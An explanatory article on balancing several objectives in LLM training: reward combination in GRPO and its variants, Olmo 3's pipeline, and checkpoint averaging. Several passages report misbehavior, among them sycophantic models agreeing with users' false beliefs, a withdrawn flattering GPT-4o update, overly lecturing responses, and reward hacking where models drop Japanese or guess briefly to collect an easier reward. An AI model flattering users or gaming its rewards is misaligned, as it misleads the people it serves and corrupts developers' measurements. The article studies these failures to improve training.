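# How Deployed AI Models Balance Many Objectives: Combined Rewards, Weight Averaging and Model Merging

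## How a deployed model is built from many training targets

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. Developers train the model in stages, and nearly every stage has its own target, such as predicting text, imitating example answers, passing tests or getting high ratings from a judge. The released model has to serve all of these purposes with one set of weights.

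Researchers call a model a policy when they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability, written π(*y* | *x*), to each possible response *y* to a prompt *x*. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. People often say that a policy "optimizes" something, usually the scores it received in training. Whether that is true of a released model depends on how developers built it and on which of several meanings of "optimizes" is intended.

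A developer may want a model's answers to be correct, safe and liked by users. Readers can follow these three aims through the whole production process of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data, intermediate models and test scores in *Olmo 3*.

### From raw text to a release

Production begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Training minimizes the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, largely from web pages, academic papers and code. Its developers then trained it on 100 billion tokens of selected material, heavy in mathematics, code and question answering. They ran this stage twice in parallel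 and merged the two resulting models. They then used a further 100 billion tokens to train the model to handle long documents. Up to this point, the training target is the likelihood of text, and nobody has scored a response for correctness, approval or safety. Developers influence the model through their choice of text.

A pretrained model continues documents, and supervised fine-tuning teaches it much of what it needs to answer questions by training it on example responses. This training uses the same formula as pretraining, applied to the words of a good answer. For Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before it answers, Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.25 million examples, most of them with responses written by other language models. They tried four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and compared the resulting checkpoints (copies of the weights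 saved during training). They used benchmarks to narrow down the candidates, then put questions to the remaining ones by hand, which they call "vibe-tests". They kept a weighted average of two checkpoints. Even at this early stage, the model depends on people's judgment as well as on the formula that training minimizes.

The developers next did preference tuning with direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. For 200,000 prompts, they took the preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a model about fifty times smaller. They relied on the difference in quality between the two models' responses instead of asking people which was better.

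In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score is the reward signal, a number that can come from a test, a rule, a learned model or user feedback. The model from which the stage starts is the initial model, here the preference-tuned checkpoint. Olmo 3 Think trained on roughly 105,000 prompts in four domains, each with its own way of scoring:

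- In mathematics, a program compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0.
- In coding, the reward depends on whether the program passes a set of test cases.
- In instruction following, a response earns 1 if it meets every constraint in the prompt, and otherwise 0.
- In general chat, another language model grades the response between 0 and 1.

The algorithm samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts their average reward from each response's reward. It then makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable.

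OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar sequence for ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a pretrained model, fine-tunes it on ideal responses, and then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Their relative weights shape the model's behavior.

Many developers also combine variants of a model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define merging as combining the parameters of several trained networks into one model without additional training. Merging tends to work when the variants were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, and weights between those of two such variants still perform well. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on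 a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, instead describes training separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then using more than ten of them as teachers for a single student model. The student learns to match their probabilities on text it writes itself. This step replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed rewards in the company's previous recipe.

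There is no standard way to combine many training targets in one model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, sorts open reasoning models into three groups: those trained by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, those trained on a teacher model's written reasoning, and those made by merging checkpoints. Newer pipelines combine these approaches. *InfiX-V1* (2026) merges fine-tuned models into a student and then distills reinforcement-learning specialists into it. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) ends with "multi-objective RL", which trains one model on learned rewards, automatic checks and task success together.

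In the last step, developers choose among whole models by weighing test results, and they don't need a formula to do so. They test a release candidate, a finished model under consideration for deployment, against capability benchmarks and behavioral targets, which are described ways of acting, such as honesty or refusing dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, post-training aimed at the values in a published constitution. To judge catastrophic risk, the company generally evaluates several snapshots during training, then bases its decision on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. OpenAI also has experts try the model and tests it on a small share of users. Despite these checks, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in April 2025 that flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days.

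### Why the targets conflict

Some of the conflict between training targets occurs within a single response. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) gives the example of a user who is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. A reply that sympathizes and agrees may please this user but would be wrong, while explaining that the Earth is a sphere may disappoint them. Tact can reduce this conflict but not always remove it. Safety can also conflict with pleasing the user, since refusing to help with something dangerous is safe but will probably displease the person who asked.

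The shared weights are another source of conflict, because training them for one purpose can change unrelated answers. Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models on responses rewritten to sound warmer, with the content meant to stay the same. On factual and medical questions, the probability of a wrong answer still rose by 7.43 percentage points on average. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Versions of three of the models trained the same way on terse, "cold" rewrites did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth, rather than the retraining itself, caused the errors. The warm models mostly scored as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, so a developer who used only those tests would have missed the problem.

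Released models show smaller shifts of the same kind. Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model shows markedly less sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) than Sonnet 4.6, but gives slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which discourage or lecture the user. These changes occurred together, but that alone does not prove that one caused the other.

Olmo 3 Think can be examined more closely because its developers tested it at four points. In the table, AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, represents correctness. AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a language model prefers a response to a rival's, is a rough proxy for user approval. The table shows test scores, not the rewards used in training.

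| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Correctness (AIME 2025) | Approval (AlpacaEval 2) | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 66.2 | 69.1 | 64.8 |
| After preference tuning | 70.7 | 78.6 | 65.3 |
| After 750 steps of reinforcement learning | 72.5 | 74.2 | 68.8 |
| After 2,300 steps | 78.1 | 69.1 | 83.6 |

Preference tuning improved all three scores, so improving one target does not have to worsen another. Reinforcement learning then raised correctness and safety but erased the entire gain in approval. These changes did not follow the list of rewards. The safety score rose most, although none of the four reward domains was safety, and the chat score fell, although general chat was one of the four.

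Which of the four checkpoints is best? The fine-tuned one is out, because the preference-tuned checkpoint beats it on every count. Each of the other three is better than its rivals at something. They form the Pareto front of this small set: the outcomes for which no alternative improves one score without worsening another. To pick one of them a developer has to say how much each score matters, and the usual way is scalarization, which turns several objectives into one number, most often by a weighted sum:

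$$R = w_1 r_{\text{correct}} + w_2 r_{\text{approval}} + w_3 r_{\text{safe}}$$

With equal weights, the last checkpoint scores highest by a wide margin. With a weight of 0.8 on approval and 0.1 on each of the others, the preference-tuned checkpoint scores highest, at about 76 compared with 71 for the last checkpoint. The same formula can score single responses during training, where the weights also determine which reply to the flat-Earth user scores higher.

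Training on such a score shifts probability from some responses to others. Researchers measure the size of the shift with the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares a policy π with a reference policy, often the initial model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In a simplified example with only two possible replies to the flat-Earth user, the initial model corrects the user with probability 0.9 and agrees with probability 0.1. After some training for approval, each reply has probability 0.5. Using natural logarithms, the divergence of the trained model from the initial one is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51. If training had changed nothing, the divergence would be zero. The order of the two models matters, since swapping them gives 0.37. Many recipes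 subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward because a model that maximizes a learned reward alone may exploit the reward's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Ettinger and colleagues left this term out.

### Three questions about "optimizing"

Once a developer has settled on a single score *R*, theory offers a clean notion of the best model. The optimal policy is the one with the highest average score over the prompts that matter, a collection *D*:

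$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,R(x,y)\,]$$

The formula is an idealization because it ranges over every possible policy, and no training run searches them all. A real run starts at the initial model, samples some responses to some prompts, moves the weights a little in a direction that should raise the score, and repeats. It returns whatever weights it has reached when it stops. The Olmo developers released their first version after 750 steps. They then continued the same run for another 21 days and ended it at step 2,300 because of limits on computing power, noting that performance "had not yet fully saturated". The choice of when to stop also affected the balance between targets, since the safety score rose by almost 15 points and the approval score fell by 5 between steps 750 and 2,300.

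Against this background, the question whether a deployed model optimizes an objective can mean three different things.

Whether training maximized one stated objective is a question about the training procedure. Showing that it did requires a function that someone wrote down and evidence that the whole process maximized it. That process includes the gradient steps, the merges, the early stops and the choices people made between checkpoints.

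A finished policy may be the best one for some objective, judged by its behavior alone and not by how it was trained. The objective can be one that nobody wrote down, as long as no available alternative would score higher on it. Whether a policy meets this standard depends largely on which functions count as objectives and which alternatives count as available.

A model represents and pursues an objective of its own if something inside the network stands for an outcome and the model chooses responses because they lead to that outcome. Performance alone doesn't show whether this is the case. Following a printed table of the best reply to every position in noughts and crosses gives optimal play, though the table does not pursue a win, and a small child who wants very much to win may still play badly.

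## Combining several reward signals in one training run

The simplest way to train a model on several rewards is to give the training algorithm only their weighted sum, *R* = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is the weight the developer chose for reward *r*ᵢ. The usual algorithm rescales this sum before updating the model, which changes how much each reward counts. Setting a weight of 1 on correctness and 0.5 on brevity therefore may not make a correct answer count twice as much as a short one. The effective weights can differ several-fold from the chosen ones, and they drift as the model improves.

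### Two ways to combine rewards

Developers sometimes score the same response with several rewards. A mathematics answer might earn one point for a correct result and another for staying under 4,000 tokens, and the algorithm adds the points. In mixed reinforcement learning, each prompt instead has its own reward, and the developer combines the rewards by putting different kinds of prompts into one training run. Olmo 3's training combines four domains this way.

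When a training run mixes tasks, the balance between them depends partly on how many prompts of each kind the developer includes. It also depends on each task's gradients, which determine the direction and size of the changes to the model's weights. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, found that some tasks produce much larger gradients than others and so dominate the updates. Yet some of these tasks improved only about as much as tasks with small gradients, and others improved much less. Differences in the tasks' rewards did not explain the imbalance. Including equal numbers of mathematics and coding prompts therefore does not guarantee that the two influence the model equally.

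### How GRPO changes the weights

The common algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of *G* responses and adds up each response's weighted rewards to get a total *R*ⱼ. It then subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

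The result is the response's advantage. Its sign determines whether training raises or lowers the response's probability, and its size determines how strongly.

For mixed prompts, dividing by the standard deviation completely cancels the weight a developer gives each reward. If a developer multiplies the coding reward by 10, the deviations from the group mean and the standard deviation both grow tenfold, so the advantages stay the same. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on route planning for vehicles, describes the division as a hidden weight of 1/σ on each group, where σ is the group's standard deviation. This hidden weight can distort the priorities that developers set through the scale of their rewards. Olmo 3's algorithm subtracts the mean without dividing, so the scale of a reward still matters there.

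When several rewards score the same response, the written weights survive in part. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of reward *i* within the group and σ_R that of the total. Let *z*ᵢ be a response's score on reward *i*, measured in standard deviations above or below the group's mean. The advantage is then

$$A = \sum_i \frac{w_i\,\sigma_i}{\sigma_R}\; z_i$$

All the rewards are divided by the same σ_R, so the effective weight of reward *i* is proportional to *w*ᵢσᵢ. A reward that varies more within the group has more influence, and a reward that gives every response the same score has none, however large *w*ᵢ is.

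The effective weights drift during training because each reward's influence depends on its standard deviation as well as its written weight. A reward of 0 or 1 that a fraction *p* of the responses earn has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1−*p*)). Suppose correctness and format have equal written weights. Early in training, half the responses have the right format but only 2% are correct. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.14, so format counts about 3.6 times as much as correctness. Later, half the responses are correct and 99% have the right format, so correctness counts about 5 times as much as format, even though the written weights are still equal.

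In real runs, models also improve on different rewards at different times. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call software tools. Its correctness reward rose for the first 25 to 30 steps and then levelled off. Its format reward stayed near zero until then and climbed afterward.

A reward whose scores vary widely can dominate the others. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. With the model Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its "translations" was a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. Scores can also vary widely just because they are noisy. In an artificial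 task with three rewards, the noisiest dominated, and GRPO learned the two steadier ones slowly or not at all.

Giving a secondary reward a small weight does little to limit its influence on hard prompts. When every response in a group is wrong, they all get the same correctness reward, so the advantages depend entirely on whichever other rewards vary. If two wrong answers differ only in a length term with weight 0.01, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes their advantages as large as they would be with a weight of 1.

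Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, blame this effect for collapses they saw when training Qwen3-1.7B to reason more briefly. The original model scored 88.8% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, using 5,553 tokens on average. After 800 steps with a length term of weight 0.01 on wrong answers, it scored 65.4% using 1,005 tokens. The evidence for this cause is weak. One of two runs without the term also collapsed, and the reward formula they give penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, which should have made wrong answers longer.

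### Normalizing each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *GDPO* that GRPO can also give different outcomes the same advantages. For example, a group might have two responses, each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1. If the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second earns both, the totals are 0 and 2, but GRPO gives the responses the same advantages as before.

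| | Totals 0 and 1 | Totals 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 1 |
| Deviations from the mean | −0.5, +0.5 | −1, +1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.7071 | 1.4142 |
| GRPO advantages | −0.7071, +0.7071 | −0.7071, +0.7071 |
| Advantages with separate normalization | −0.7071, +0.7071 | −1.4142, +1.4142 |

The table uses the standard deviation that divides by *G* − 1. Dividing by *G* instead gives GRPO advantages of −1 and +1 in both groups. Either way, a response that satisfies both rewards gets no larger an advantage than one that satisfies a single reward.

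The proposed remedy, GDPO, normalizes each reward within the group before adding the results, as in the last row. It then normalizes the sums over the whole batch of prompts, so that using more rewards does not make the updates larger. Some ties remain. If one response earns only the first reward and the other only the second, each response's normalized scores cancel and both advantages are zero.

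MO-GRPO had already normalized each reward separately, without the batch step. In the Japanese experiment, the Llama model trained with it scored 0.66 for accuracy and 0.69 for readability. A language model acting as judge preferred its translations to the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the GRPO-trained model's.

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. For tool calling, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each method. GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy, with 80.7% of responses in the correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so that totals of 0 and 2 gave larger advantages than totals of 0 and 1. This version reached 29.3% accuracy, but 0% of its responses were in the correct format.

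In mathematics, the two rewards were for a correct answer and for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Before this training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.8% on problems from the 2024 AIME competition and exceeded the limit in 91.5% of responses. GDPO reduced the share of overlong responses to 6.5% and left accuracy almost unchanged at 29.4%. GRPO reduced the share to 10.8%, but accuracy fell to 23.1%. Larger models lost some accuracy on these problems with either method, though less with GDPO. On several easier benchmarks, the two methods scored similarly, and GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead.

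Even with separate normalization, changing a reward's weight does not reliably change the model's behavior. Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. The share of overlong responses on AIME changed by less than half a percentage point with GRPO and by at most 1.3 points with GDPO. Only lowering the weight to 0.25 had a clear effect. Both methods had maximized the length reward within about 100 steps, because it was much easier to earn than the correctness reward.

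Changing the reward itself worked better. When a response could earn the length point only if it was correct, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO scored 57.7% on AIME, up from its original 55.4%, and exceeded the length limit 12.3% of the time.

The problem here comes from summing the rewards as well as from normalizing them. Suppose a short guess always earns the brevity point and never the correctness point, while a careful solution is correct 90% of the time but never short. With equal weights, the guess is worth 1 and the solution 0.9 on average, so a model maximizes the sum by guessing. Halving the weight on brevity fixes the problem on this prompt, but not on a harder one where the careful solution is correct only 30% of the time, since the guess is then worth 0.5 and the solution 0.3.

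In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this result in a simplified setting. If the rule for combining two rewards treats them alike and one is easier to earn, GRPO's average update leads the model to the behavior that earns the easier reward, regardless of how it behaved at the start. In their experiments, models trained with separate normalization collapsed in the same way, and lowering the weight on the easier reward delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

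They give the example of a model asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, it worked out the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens, but after training on correctness plus brevity, it gave the wrong answer, 1, in 8 tokens with no working. Like Liu and colleagues, they got better results by giving credit for the second reward only when the first was satisfied. With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 58.1% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22.0% when they added the rewards together.

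### Changing the weights during training

Separate normalization can also amplify noise. Once a model nearly always earns a reward, the few remaining differences between responses may be noise, but GDPO stretches them to the same scale as differences on a reward the model is still learning. Two methods from 2026 therefore reduce the weight of rewards the model has mostly mastered.

SAW weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean over the current batch. For a reward of 0 or 1 this equals √((1−*p*)/*p*), which is 3 when 10% of responses earn the reward and one third when 90% do. SA-MRPO, from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measures how close the average reward is to its maximum. If *s* is the batch average as a fraction of the possible range, the new weight is

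$$\tilde{w}_k = w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

Setting γ = 0 gives GDPO, while setting γ = 1 reduces the weight of a reward that 90% of responses earn to a tenth of its assigned value.

For rewards of 0 or 1, SAW and SA-MRPO are similar. When SAW is added to GRPO, it multiplies each reward by σ/*p*, and GRPO's own calculation contributes another factor of σ. If the spread within groups is similar to the spread over the batch, the product is σ²/*p*, which equals 1−*p*, the same factor SA-MRPO uses when γ = 1.

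He and colleagues report mostly small gains from SAW. On tool calling with a 3-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy from 36.27% to 36.35% when added to GRPO and from 35.58% to 36.62% when added to GDPO. On a summarization task, adding it to GRPO raised scores from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20. SAW added less than 3% to training time, whereas a competing method that computes a separate gradient for each reward added about 160% to 190%.

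Wang and colleagues tested several methods on one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with rewards for correctness and shorter responses. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks, and the ± figures are standard deviations across training runs.

| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.8 | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2 ± 0.7 | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6 ± 1.0 | 487 |
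| SAW | 47.4 ± 1.7 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9 ± 2.1 | 856 |

All five rows are for the same model, and the four trained versions had the same two rewards, but their accuracy differs by almost 17 points. SA-MRPO's lead over SAW is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is uncertain which of the two is more accurate. Both are clearly more accurate than GRPO, with responses of nearly the same length. GDPO was less accurate but gave much shorter responses, which some developers may prefer.

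SA-MRPO can overestimate how much a reward can still improve. If a grader is noisy and even excellent responses average 0.7, the formula counts the remaining 0.3 as room for improvement and keeps weight on that reward.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing GRPO's divisor, which is normally the standard deviation of the total reward. The variance of the total is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of rewards, including each reward with itself, so a reward on a large numerical scale can dominate it. In the paper's example with three rewards, one accounts for 91% of the sum. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which do not depend on scale.

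The deviations from the group's mean total don't change, so within a group the rewards keep the same relative influence as in GRPO. Only the size of each group's effect on the model changes. A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way solved 24.1% of test problems from the programming site LeetCode on the first attempt, compared with 15.8% for GRPO and 16.2% for GDPO. However, 80.7% of its programs ran without errors, compared with 85.5% for GRPO.

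### What GRPO maximizes

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective even when there is only one reward. Let *p* be the probability that the model answers a question correctly, with a reward *r* of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training that simply raises *p* follows the gradient

$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - p)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

Subtracting *p* from the reward makes no difference on average, because the probabilities of all responses must always add up to 1 and so the average of ∇log π is zero. In a large group, the mean reward is close to *p* and the standard deviation is close to √(*p*(1−*p*)). GRPO's average update is therefore

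$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

The last step uses the chain rule and the fact that the derivative of 2 arcsin √*p* with respect to *p* is 1/√(*p*(1−*p*)). *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives this result and similar ones for other algorithms. For example, training only on the model's own correct answers approximately performs gradient ascent on log *p*.

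With a single question the change hardly matters, because 2 arcsin √*p* rises whenever *p* does. With many questions, the change affects which ones the model improves on. Suppose an update raises the success rate on one question from 1% to 8% and lowers it on another from 50% to 40%. The average success rate falls from 25.5% to 24%, but the sum of the two arcsine terms rises by about 0.17, so the model has improved by GRPO's measure.

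Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this objective, or any other rescaling, to *p* itself. They add that a flexible enough model trained to the maximum would answer every question correctly under any of them. Real runs stop earlier, so the choice can still affect the released model.

The extra weight on hard questions also has a limit. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates that if *p* is 0.0001 and each group has 128 responses, about 98.7% of groups produce no update because they contain no correct answer. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) shows that the sum of the absolute advantages in a group is largest when half the responses succeed. GRPO therefore favors hard questions more than training on *p* would, but it still gets the strongest training signal from questions of medium difficulty.

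When GRPO trains on the sum of several rewards, its average update is generally not the gradient of any single objective. The arcsine objective for a single 0-or-1 reward arises because that reward's standard deviation depends only on its mean, which is not true of a total. A group of responses can average 1 because every response scores 1, with a standard deviation of 0, or because half score 0 and half score 2, with a standard deviation of 1. Since GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it multiplies the gradient of the average total by a factor that is not a function of that average. For any one prompt, the average update still points toward a higher total.

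Separate normalization restores an objective when the rewards are all 0 or 1 and the groups are large. Each reward then contributes its own arcsine, and the update for a prompt follows the gradient of

$$\sum_i w_i \cdot 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_i}$$

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of earning reward *i*. GDPO's batch step rescales every update in the batch by the same factor, so it changes the length of the step and not its direction. What GDPO climbs in this case is not the weighted sum of rewards that the developer wrote down.

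Another exception is a reward that depends on the other responses in the group, such as a score for beating them in comparisons. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that GRPO's update may then not be the gradient of any objective, even with one reward.

### Reward mixes that developers have disclosed

Research papers often give their reward formulas in full. The coding reward in Hu and colleagues' experiments has seven parts. Passing all tests has a weight of 0.60, similarity to a reference program 0.30, running without errors 0.25 and speed 0.20. Format, valid syntax and successful compilation have weights of 0.05 each. A program needs valid syntax and has to compile and run before it can pass the tests, so one that passes them all scores at least 0.95.

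The ranges of the scores can also act as implicit weights. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a research project on safe tool use, adds a safety score from 0 to 3 and a format score from 0 to 2. It then subtracts a penalty that grows by one point for every 400 tokens beyond the first 400 in a turn. A turn of 1,200 tokens therefore loses two points, which cancels out a perfect format score.

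Reports on released models describe similar combinations. According to Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with rule-based rewards for correct outcomes, length penalties and a reward for keeping to one language, using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), on a family of reasoning models, describes a reward of −1 whenever the reasoning contains words in a different language from the prompt. Its developers also raised the length limit during training, from 24,000 tokens to compress overlong reasoning, to 32,000 and finally 40,000 to encourage longer reasoning.

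Other developers keep some objectives apart. *MindGPT-4ov* (2025) describes a model for images and text that was trained with a length reward throughout the first stage of reinforcement learning, then preference-tuned on selected examples in a separate stage. The developers of Mellum 2 used only rewards that a program can check, because noise from a learned reward model "could dominate the gradient signal", according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). They also ran reinforcement learning twice, with a different mix of prompts each time, to produce one model that answers directly and another that reasons at length first.

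## Averaging checkpoints from a single run

Each training update uses a small batch of data, so it moves the model's weights only roughly in the right direction. The weights therefore keep fluctuating, and checkpoints saved close together can get noticeably different scores on the same test. Checkpoint averaging reduces this noise. The developer averages each weight across several checkpoints from one run and uses the result as a model, without further training.

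Unlike summing rewards, averaging checkpoints from a single run usually does not require a developer to choose a balance between objectives. The checkpoints all come from training on one loss (the quantity that training minimizes), and their average can be closer to the minimum of that loss than any single checkpoint is. Averaging models trained separately on different rewards does require choosing a balance, because their losses have different minima.

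### Uniform, exponential and weighted averages

For checkpoints θ₁ to θₖ, ordered from oldest to newest, the general formula is

$$\bar\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i = 1$$

A uniform average sets every *c*ᵢ to 1/*k*. A linearly weighted average makes *c*ᵢ proportional to *i*, so with ten checkpoints the newest counts for 18% and the oldest for 2%. An exponential moving average updates a running total each time a new checkpoint arrives:

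$$\bar\theta_i = \alpha\,\theta_i + (1-\alpha)\,\bar\theta_{i-1}$$

With α = 0.2, the newest checkpoint makes up 20% of the running average, the one before it 16% and the one before that 12.8%. This method needs only one extra copy of the weights. Some reinforcement learning recipes also use the running average as the reference model for a KL penalty.

The modern practice began with stochastic weight averaging, which Izmailov and colleagues introduced in 2018, building on work by Polyak and Juditsky from 1992. The method keeps the learning rate high, or cycles it up and down, and averages weights from different points in training (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, *Extra-Merge*, 2026). The averaged networks ended up in wider minima, where the loss rises more slowly as the weights change, and did better on new data than networks trained in the standard way. The thesis *Model Merging* (2026) treats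 Polyak averaging and exponential moving averages as special cases of merging, applied to consecutive checkpoints.

Developers can also weight checkpoints by quality. Yu and Choi (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging*, made each checkpoint's weight inversely proportional to its training loss. Because losses barely differ late in training, this is almost a uniform average, so they added a penalty that grows with a checkpoint's rank. They tested the method on a 2-billion-parameter model, training only small add-on modules. The best average scored 1.76% higher, in relative terms, than the final checkpoint on mathematics, and 0.99% higher on toxicity and truthfulness tests after training on human preferences. They picked the windows and penalties using the same benchmarks, so this selection may account for part of the small gains.

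### Why averaging lowers the loss

Near a minimum θ*, the loss for a single weight is approximately a parabola:

$$L(\theta) \approx L(\theta^*) + \tfrac{h}{2}(\theta - \theta^*)^2$$

Here *h* is the curvature, which is large when the loss rises steeply. Suppose noise scatters the checkpoints around θ* with variance σ². The expected value of (θ − θ\*)² is then σ², so a single checkpoint's expected loss is *h*σ²/2 above the minimum. The mean of *k* independent checkpoints has variance σ²/*k*, and its expected excess loss is

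$$\frac{h\sigma^2}{2k}$$

Averaging ten independent checkpoints would therefore remove 90% of the excess loss that comes from noise.

Real checkpoints are not independent, because each one starts where the last one stopped. If every pair has correlation ρ, the excess loss of the average is

$$\frac{h\sigma^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}$$

With ρ = 0.5, averaging ten checkpoints removes only 45% of the excess loss, and no number of checkpoints can remove more than half. Averaging works better when the checkpoints' errors are negatively correlated. When *h* = 2, the excess loss is the squared distance from the minimum. If one checkpoint is 0.3 too high and another is 0.2 too low, their excess losses are 0.09 and 0.04, and their average has an excess loss of 0.0025. If both are too high, by 0.3 and 0.2, their average has an excess loss of 0.0625, which is worse than the better checkpoint.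 *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a ByteDance study presented at the NeurIPS conference, also finds that averaging models with many weights helps most when the checkpoints' errors point in opposing directions.

The correlation fades faster where the curvature *h* is higher. With learning rate η, one training step on the parabola multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − η*h* and adds fresh noise, so checkpoints *m* steps apart have correlation (1 − η*h*)ᵐ. After 500 steps, this is under 0.01 in a steep direction where η*h* = 0.01, but 0.95 in a flat one where η*h* = 0.0001. Averaging therefore removes noise mainly in the steep directions.

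Zhou and colleagues observed this pattern in GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters. The point halfway between neighboring checkpoints, saved 500 steps apart, had a lower loss than either checkpoint. They attribute this to training bouncing between the steep walls of a valley while moving slowly along its floor. Averages of eight checkpoints moved along the floor almost in a straight line. When Zhou and colleagues extended that line beyond the newest average, they found still lower losses without further training, so the model still had some way to go along the floor after averaging had removed the bouncing.

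The benefit of adding checkpoints shrinks quickly. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, averaged different numbers of checkpoints from the last 80 billion tokens of a run with a 16-billion-parameter model:

| Checkpoints averaged | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average benchmark score | 60.33 | 62.77 | 63.36 | 63.78 | 63.63 |

### What averaging does to the balance between objectives

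Suppose a single weight θ affects two losses, θ² for correctness and (θ − 1)² for user approval. Training on their sum leads to θ = 0.5. If noise leaves one checkpoint at 0.3 and another at 0.7, their correctness losses are 0.09 and 0.49, and their approval losses are 0.49 and 0.09. Each loss averages 0.29 over the two checkpoints. Averaging the weights instead gives θ = 0.5, where both losses are 0.25. The averaged model therefore improves on the checkpoints' average loss for both objectives, but it doesn't match the best checkpoint's 0.09 on either.

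The weights in the training loss set the balance between objectives, and averaging the checkpoints doesn't change it. If correctness counted three times as much, the minimum would be at 0.25, and the checkpoints and their average would lie around that point.

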